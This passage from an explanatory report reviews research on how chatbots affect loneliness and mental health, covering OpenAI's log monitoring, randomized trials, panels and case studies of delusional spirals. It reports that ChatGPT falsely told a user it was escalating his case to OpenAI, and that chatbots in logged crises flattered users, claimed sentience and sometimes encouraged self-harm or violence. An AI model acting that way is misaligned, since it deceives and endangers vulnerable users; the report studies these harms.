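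A different group at OpenAI looks for dangerous conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes it as a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. One worker, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. The classifier example suggests why such a team would struggle. Applied to 800 million users, that classifier would flag about 1.25 million people a week, roughly 800,000 of them wrongly. Spending one minute on each flagged person would take more than 500 full-time reviewers, and one minute is hardly enough to understand a long conversation with someone in crisis.

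Stored chats can also end up where neither the user nor the company intended. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI publicly objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The newspaper replied that no user's privacy was at risk because the court had ordered anonymized samples under a protective order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*. TechRepublic was skeptical because people can often re-identify anonymized data. An earlier order in the case, from May 2025, had required OpenAI to preserve deleted chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days. Keeping more conversations lets a company study its product's effects better and over longer periods, but it also leaves more data that could be lost, leaked or handed over.

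### What the logs leave out

Companies can miss problems in their users' conversations that they aren't looking for. When users began to have disturbing conversations with ChatGPT in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation.

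In at least one case, a company could have found evidence of harm in a user's conversations. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review.

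This transcript is unusual because Brooks could explain what happened to him. Normally, the record ends when the person stops typing. Someone who writes about suicide and never returns may have found help, moved to another chatbot or died, and the log will look the same. OpenAI does not routinely collect even basic facts that researchers would want to account for, such as a user's gender or previous experience with AI.

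OpenAI also wrote the definition of "heightened" attachment, built the classifier that detects it and holds the conversations needed to check the result. If OpenAI later reports a lower rate, readers will have to work out whether users or the definition changed, and researchers will need the company's consent to see the logs.

Most importantly, logs include no comparison group. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, 0.15%, measures how many people in crisis ChatGPT reaches, which is a good reason to make its replies safe. But we cannot use it to work out how many people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may leave some users worse off and others better off, and we could not see either effect in the total.

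Evidence about remedies has the same gap. After the platform study, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months until reports emerged of serious harm to some users, according to the copy of the Times investigation carried by the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI now has such reminders. In October 2026 it said that users paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, and cited this as a sign that its measures were working, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). But people who have been chatting for a long time are likely to stop soon anyway. The reminder did almost nothing if 45% of them would have stopped in those five minutes without it, but worked very well if only 10% would have.

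OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of users. But Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being.

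## Randomized experiments on users

A company that withheld its break reminders from randomly chosen users would be running a randomized experiment, the most direct way to separate a product's effect from selection effects.

Any gap in loneliness between chatbot users and non-users has two parts:

observed gap = average effect of the chatbot on its users + gap that would exist even if nobody used it

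The second part is the selection effect. If a coin flip decides who gets the chatbot, the groups will be alike on average in every trait, including those nobody measured, so the selection effect averages zero. Chance can still make the groups differ, but the differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

A randomized experiment can isolate the effects only of what researchers assign at random. If they randomly assign people to a warm or a cold chatbot, they learn which of the two is better, but not whether either is better than no chatbot. If they let people choose how long to chat, any comparison of heavy with light users is again subject to the selection effect.

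### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ran alongside OpenAI's platform study of voice users. The researchers asked US adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary text, a voice with a professional manner, or an "engaging" voice more expressive in tone and content. They also assigned one of three conversation types: anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished, or about 109 for each of the nine combinations.

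The table gives results from the first version of the paper (March 2025), adjusted for each person's starting scores. The last two columns are regression coefficients.

| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Engaging voice compared with text | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
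| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Emotional dependence covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. People who used the professional voice also ended with slightly lower loneliness (−0.04), dependence (−0.07) and problematic use (−0.03) than people who used text. People given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (+0.03), but slightly less dependent (−0.06).

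These differences are small. Even the largest voice effect, 0.11 for dependence, is at most about 0.15 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread.

The voice results were also shaky. Fang and colleagues held daily time constant in these estimates, but the assigned mode had changed how long people chatted, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who chatted for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group but about average for the engaging voice group, so comparing the two undoes part of the randomization. In their revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers found no significant effects of either the assigned mode or the assigned conversation type.

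In the revision, people who used the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But participants chose how long to chat, with daily averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment. Adjusting for starting scores removes some of the selection effect, but it can't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab acknowledged in their joint statement that the link was not causal. To find out whether time spent chatting itself does harm, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by asking one group to chat for five minutes a day and another for forty.

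At the end of the month, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less than at the start. Since everyone had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the season.

Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, whose model all the participants used. The MIT team ran the trial and registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome outcome quietly. OpenAI presented the trial as a way to get "causal insights" into features such as the model's personality and voice. In the revised results, the researchers could not detect any effect of those features.

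### Chatbots compared with games, people and nothing

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues had people chat with a companion chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness scores fell by about 8 points during a session, from an average of 37. But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, and the researchers suggested this might be because the daily check-ins felt caring. The drop in the MIT trial could have the same cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review that Harvard Business School partly funded, describes the relief as acute rather than durable because it did not build up from one session to the next.

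In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano of Princeton randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the study didn't randomize that perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

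De Freitas's review covers two further trials. In one, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have helped them, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In the other, a six-week trial, college students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who received nothing.

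The most informative recent trial tested what happens when people stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. They randomly assigned about half to abstain for 14 days and the rest for one day, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants to keep participants from using them. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and broader well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

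Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for companionship. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. If ordinary use replaces small contacts like these, a company won't find the effect by searching its logs for emotional conversations.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The loneliness result was barely statistically significant, and participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. At the follow-up, they reported using AI much less than the other group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups, so the self-reports may be unreliable.

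### Warmth, flattery and memory

Other researchers have randomized the chatbot's manner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by a team mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, 2,028 British adults chatted with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To control how relationship-seeking the replies were, the team added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal calculations. Scaling the vector up or down varied the replies from cold and formal to very warm.

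In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, but the difference in attachment had not faded in the same way. People with warm models reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The trial was large enough to rule out a moderate effect, which Guingrich and Graziano's small trial could easily have missed, at least for warm models compared with cold ones over a month.

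Moderate warmth produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on a scale where the moderate setting was 0.5 and the warmest was 1. They also found that models were getting warmer each year.

The researchers also randomly assigned the topic of conversation. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed British politics. Based on a separate group who chatted only once, the researchers thought it more likely that the political conversations had helped than that the emotional ones had done harm. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself because they had not randomly assigned people to the separate group.

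People seem to act on what chatbots tell them, which makes a chatbot's manner matter more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic model came away less willing to act for the other person's benefit than those who talked to the other one. But the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic model to take the view that the user was in the wrong, so the difference may have arisen because flattery made people less considerate or because criticism made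 them more so.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The researchers also followed 1,364 people through three weeks of repeated conversations. Those with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had labeled this measure exploratory in advance. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

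To test the effect of giving a chatbot personal information about its users, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask one for relationship advice daily for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third group's had neither. Personal information made no detectable difference on most measures, including closeness to the chatbot, which rose over the week in all three groups. Comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the memory group and in the group without personal information, but the trial can't show that the chatbot was the cause because it had no group without one.

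All the authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the company controlled both the trial and its publication. An internal board gave the ethics approval. The company deserves some credit for publishing mostly null results, although the finding that memory changes little is also convenient for a company that offers memory as a feature.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. By chance alone, the difference between the groups' averages will vary with a standard error of √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for the power. Setting d = 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives

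n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The table applies this formula to the trials, assuming that each divided its participants equally.

| Trial | Where the authors worked | People per group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | MIT, OpenAI | 327 per mode | 0.22 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Princeton | 92 | 0.42 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Mainly Oxford, UK AI Security Institute | 811 (warm or cold) | 0.14 |
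| Ibrahim and colleagues | Oxford, Stanford, UK AI Security Institute | 341 | 0.22 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 331 | 0.22 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stanford, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon | 312 | 0.23 |

Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for starting scores. If starting and final scores have a correlation of ρ, adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − ρ². With ρ at 0.8, the MIT trial could detect an effect of about 0.13 instead of 0.22. Adjustment and repeated surveys also explain how Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.10 with only about 300 people per group. But when a trial is barely large enough to detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance, so the true effect may be smaller.

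Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires about 40,000 people per group. No university has run a trial of that size on chatbots, but 80,000 people is one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Such a small effect can still matter across that many users. If loneliness follows a normal curve and a change to the chatbot makes every user lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations, the share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.28% to 2.39%. That is about 1.3 million more very lonely people.

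Rarer outcomes need larger groups. To detect a product change that raised the weekly rate of suicidal planning or intent by a tenth, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.165%, a company would need about 1.1 million people per group, even before allowing for classifier errors. The groups together would still be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and nobody would have to answer a survey.

### Scoring A/B tests on well-being

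AI companies constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. But they mostly score these tests on which version people prefer and whether they come back, and usually don't measure whether it is good for them. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 did not stop its release.

The trials give good reason to think that such scores can favor the wrong version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, although that style lowered social satisfaction over three weeks. Developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, where Kirk and colleagues found that warm models have their greatest advantage. In the MIT trial, people used the engaging voice for 42% longer than text, with no detectable benefit, so a developer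 comparing versions by minutes of use would have picked that voice.

A company could run a better A/B test by asking a random sample of users in each group a few questions about loneliness and time with other people, when the test starts and again some weeks later. To measure slow effects, it would have to keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. This costs money because engineers have to maintain two versions, and users in that group may miss improvements.

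Most people ignore surveys, but a company with enough users can still get enough answers. If 5% respond, it has to show the questions to 800,000 people per group to get 40,000 answers. A low response rate does not bias the comparison if the change being tested does not affect who responds. But if the new version drives unhappy people away and the survey appears only inside the app, the new version will look better than it is, so the company would need to contact people who have left.

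A company would also have to expect false alarms. Out of 1,000 tests of harmless changes, about 25 would show a statistically significant decline in well-being by chance. Repeating any test with a worrying result before acting on it would remove most of these false alarms but cause some delay.

### Consent

University researchers need approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, while a company running an A/B test usually relies only on its terms of service. This is arguably harmless when the company honestly does not know which of two versions is better for people, since releasing an untested change to everyone would expose more people to it and teach the company less. That reasoning fails when the company suspects that one version does harm, because it would then be assigning people to that version in order to measure the harm.

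Phang and colleagues want people to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, which would limit research less than it might seem. A company with a billion users can easily find eighty thousand volunteers, and they can agree to take part without knowing which version they will get. Random assignment works as well among volunteers as among other users, although volunteers may react differently from people who decline. Experiments on children are harder to arrange because they would presumably need parents' consent as well. The MIT trial excluded anyone under 18, so it did not measure how chatbots affect teenagers.

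Researchers also have to watch for harm while a trial is running. Before the main DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions for every group. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout the month. Companies could add similar checks to their A/B tests and decide in advance when to stop a test.

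### What a short survey can measure

A survey of a few questions gives a noisy measure of a person's well-being. If half of the variation in answers to a single question about loneliness is noise, a company needs 80,000 people per group instead of 40,000 to detect the same underlying effect of 0.02. A company with a billion users can easily include that many.

Bias is more serious, because larger groups do not reduce it. People don't always describe their own behavior accurately, as the ChatGPT records in Zhao and colleagues' trial suggest. Similarly, in Akbulut and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions reported opening up no more than other participants did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster. If a change to the chatbot also changes how people answer survey questions, the results will be biased toward one version.

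The timing of the questions matters for the same reason. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but a month of warm conversations did not measurably improve their emotional health. A survey given at the end of each chat would have favored the warm model. It would be better to ask a few days later, and to ask about events, such as how many people someone saw in person yesterday. Fondness for a chatbot probably biases that kind of answer less than it biases a rating of one's own happiness.

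## Surveys, long-term panels and case reports

None of the trials above lasted longer than six weeks, and none was large enough to detect rare crises. To study longer periods and rarer harms, researchers have to observe people who chose for themselves how to use a chatbot. They can survey the same people repeatedly, which is called a panel, or start with people who came to harm and examine their earlier chatbot use.

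### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The Stanford-led team measured engagement by intensity (how much people used the chatbots and how far these had become part of daily life), use for companionship, and self-disclosure (how readily people told the chatbots personal things). They measured well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

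Engagement at the start had no significant direct link to well-being at follow-up a year later (−0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations), after adjustment for starting well-being and engagement at follow-up. There were small indirect links through engagement at follow-up. People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged at follow-up, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for each of the other measures.

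A second set of indirect links ran through time spent with other people. An extra standard deviation of intensity at follow-up was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with people, and an extra standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between intensity and well-being that is again about −0.02.

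Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that less time with people mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being. For intensity, less time with people accounted for about −0.02 of the link and −0.06 remained, so it explains less than a third. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. Engagement, time with people and well-being at follow-up all come from the same survey, so a single event such as a breakup could have changed all three. The researchers asked about time with people only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. They reran the analysis with simulated values for engagement between the two surveys. The link to well-being stayed negative but weakened as the values moved closer to the starting measurement. We would expect this if unhappiness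 leads to chatbot use, but also if only recent use matters.

The panel lost 63% of its members, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where they were recruited. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact, 439 took part. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who dropped out, so the panel provides the least evidence about the heaviest users.

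Dropout could also bias the result in either direction. If heavy users whose lives improved were more likely to stop taking paid surveys, the remaining heavy users would look worse off even if chatbots had no effect. The panel would miss the worst harm if heavy users who became very unwell were more likely to stop. The researchers used a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning, but it can't fully account for unmeasured events during the year. The links are so small that a modest bias could create them or hide much larger ones.

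The panel gives firmer evidence about how use changes over time. Of the 439 people in it, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits the "relational drift" that Wei described, at least for people who keep using the chatbots.

### Does loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used a design better suited to working out which comes first. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In simplified form, such a study fits two equations:

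isolation next time = *a* × isolation now + *b* × chatbot use now

chatbot use next time = *c* × chatbot use now + *d* × isolation now

If *d* is positive, lonely people go on to use chatbots more. If *b* is positive, people who use chatbots more go on to feel lonelier.

Folk and Dunn found evidence for both when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which a chatbot is less likely to change. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and researchers who try several measures are more likely to find an effect on one of them by chance. Folk and Dunn also urge caution.

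This panel also lost people, and 979 of its 2,149 participants completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Only 26 to 30% used chatbots socially at any one time, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The results therefore describe fairly ordinary users, whereas everyone in the Stanford-led panel had started out on a platform built around invented characters.

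The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use makes people lonely, because the first effect held on both measures. A company that sees lonely people among its heavy users should therefore expect much of the pattern to come from lonely people choosing chatbots.

### The most attached were the least lonely

A third study, *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026), seems to point the other way. It sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five profiles, based on their motives and how close they felt to the AI. Both outcomes in the table are scored from 1 to 7.

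| Profile | Share of sample | Loneliness | Sense of closeness and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The most attached group was the least lonely, but it had only about 30 people, and the profiles explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. They explained 34% of the variation in closeness and care, partly because the researchers had used people's sense of bonding with the AI to define the profiles.

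This one-time survey can't show whether close bonds relieve loneliness or less lonely people form them more easily. People whose bond with a chatbot went badly may also have quit before the survey, which would make the remaining attached users look better off.

### When a companion changes

Companies often alter or withdraw chatbots that people have become attached to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The events include the closure of the companion app Soulmate, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025.

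For 19 of the events, the researchers analyzed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments written in communities devoted to the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Classifiers labeled each post for signs of distress. To account for unrelated events, they also included forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa in the model.

After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the uncertainty interval for the second estimate included zero. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring that to about 1.1%. Suicidal expression rose much more when a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or form of conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company didn't help users with the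 transition, for example by letting them export conversations or keep using the old version for a while.

These figures describe posts rather than people. Upset users probably post more after a change while contented ones stay quiet, so the share of distressed posts could rise even if nobody's mental health got worse. The study by Do and colleagues also generally included a change only if users had visibly objected to it or it cut off access altogether, so its average overstates the effect of a typical update.

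In half of the 30 events, the company acted for safety or to comply with laws, app-store policies or other outside rules. So a company that discovers its chatbot is harming some users may distress others if it fixes the problem abruptly. That risk justifies planning the transition, but not leaving a dangerous model in place.

### Surveys of teenagers

A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that around three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion and more than half do so at least a few times a month. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites another survey, in which only 13% used generative AI for emotional support. Both findings can be right, since a teenager may chat with an invented character for fun without looking for comfort. The same paper cites a third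 survey, in which 42% said that they *or someone they know* had had an AI companion in the past year. That figure doesn't show how many teenagers have one, because a single user may have dozens of acquaintances.

These surveys measure how common use is, but not its effects. The two panels, the profile study, and the MIT and OpenAI trial included only adults, so there is least evidence about how the products affect minors, the age group that has worried lawmakers most.

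### How cases bring a harm to light

Case reports can reveal harms that survey designers didn't think to ask about. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The emails alerted the company to the problem, according to the New York Times investigation in Khaleej Times. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

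The Times later collected accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of these patients had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and concluded that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two before the crimes. Clinicians also described benefits, such as patients practicing skills between sessions.

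Health records allow a more systematic search. Moore and colleagues cite a review in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Clinicians usually record chatbot use only if it comes up and seems relevant, so the search will miss cases. It will also include some patients who would have become ill anyway.

### The chat logs of 19 people

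Moore and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford, came closest to showing how such a crisis develops. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The users' delusions were often about AI sentience or pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel. About 21% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. More than 70% were sycophantic under a broad definition that counted even restating the user's point to show understanding.

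In the logs, user and chatbot each seemed to encourage the other to go further. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to express romantic interest.

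The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. For 82 messages about violence toward others, the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the user, 33% and 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up, since 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

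The hand checks also show that automated labels can be unreliable. The researchers rejected the label for 51 of the 133 messages the model had flagged as violent.

The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so they couldn't learn how often similar conversations end harmlessly. The large share of messages involving GPT-4o doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models, since it was ChatGPT's default for much of the period.

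### Why cases cannot give a rate or prove a cause

Calculating a rate of harm requires counts of both the people harmed and the people at risk. The Times's tally of nearly 50 depends on who contacted reporters and how long the reporters looked, so dividing it by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would give a meaninglessly low rate of about one in 16 million. The psychiatrist's two in 30 is a proportion of defendants sent to her for evaluation, not of chatbot users.

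It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a user's psychosis, because some users would have developed it anyway. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 160,000 people a year, many of whom would probably talk to the chatbot about their new beliefs. Reporters could find 50 such cases even if the chatbot had no effect.

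Individual cases often have several possible causes too. Becker's Behavioral Health describes a healthcare professional who, after two nights of chatbot use, became convinced that her dead brother was communicating with her. She was also restless and taking medication for ADHD. Drug use and lack of sleep can both trigger psychosis, as a psychiatrist explains in Star Tribune's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*

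Some details in a case report make it more likely that the chatbot played a causal role. A log may show that the chatbot introduced the false belief, or that the user had doubts and the chatbot persuaded the user to dismiss them. It also helps to know whether the person recovered after they stopped using the chatbot and relapsed after they started again. Doctors often use the same test for suspected side effects of drugs.

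Researchers could estimate how much chatbots raise the risk of psychosis by comparing earlier chatbot use among patients newly admitted with psychosis and similar patients admitted for other reasons. Such a case-control study would let them examine a rare harm without following millions of people. They would still have to establish when the symptoms began, since early psychosis may lead people to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm, including borderline cases, with researchers and health authorities, which would make such studies easier.

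### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The evidence is most consistent on time spent with other people. In the Stanford-led panel, more engaged users spent less time with others, but the survey couldn't establish the direction of cause. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people randomly assigned to give up AI for two weeks reported meeting more people in person. The two studies have different weaknesses, so together they make it more plausible that chatbots displace some human contact.

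Findings on loneliness depend partly on when researchers measure it. Trials often find that people feel less lonely right after a conversation with a chatbot, while Folk and Dunn found slightly more isolation months later. A chatbot could well have both effects. The immediate relief may also have little to do with the chatbot itself. In the trial Dunn helped run that compared a chatbot with a human peer, the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did.

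Studies conflict on who benefits from AI companions. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. But in a survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, using AI for companionship was associated with lower loneliness, especially among people with fewer human connections, while emotional dependence on the AI was associated with higher loneliness. A large Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* also linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people. Differences in age, culture and product may explain the conflict, as may selection effects, which can differ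 between groups.

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. This is another possible explanation for why trials find small average effects despite the severe cases, since some users would get worse while others got better. But it fits poorly with the Japanese result, and 30 interviews can't settle the matter.

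Randomized trials could test the idea by comparing the spread of scores in each group as well as the averages. If a chatbot left average loneliness unchanged but widened the spread by 5%, the share of people more than two original standard deviations above the average would rise from 2.3% to 2.8%, assuming a normal curve. Detecting that change in spread would take about 3,300 people per group, roughly four times as many as in the largest trial above.

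## Testing and research by outsiders

People outside the companies also test chatbots directly, and what they can find depends on their access.

The easiest way for outsiders to test a product is to open an ordinary account. They need nobody's permission, and they see the product as users do, including parts that a test of the model alone would miss, such as parental alerts and the form for reporting bad answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one such test of the reporting form. But testers with ordinary accounts can't see why a safety system did or didn't act.

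Companies also invite some outside testers, as three did with Transluce. Invited testers can work on a model before its release or without its outer filters, which helps them identify which part of a system failed. But the company sets the terms and does not have to invite the testers back.

Researchers who receive conversation data can study real users. Moore and colleagues got their 19 chat logs from the users themselves, so they could follow whole crises but couldn't estimate how common such conversations are. For that, researchers would need a company's full logs or a random sample of them.

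### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

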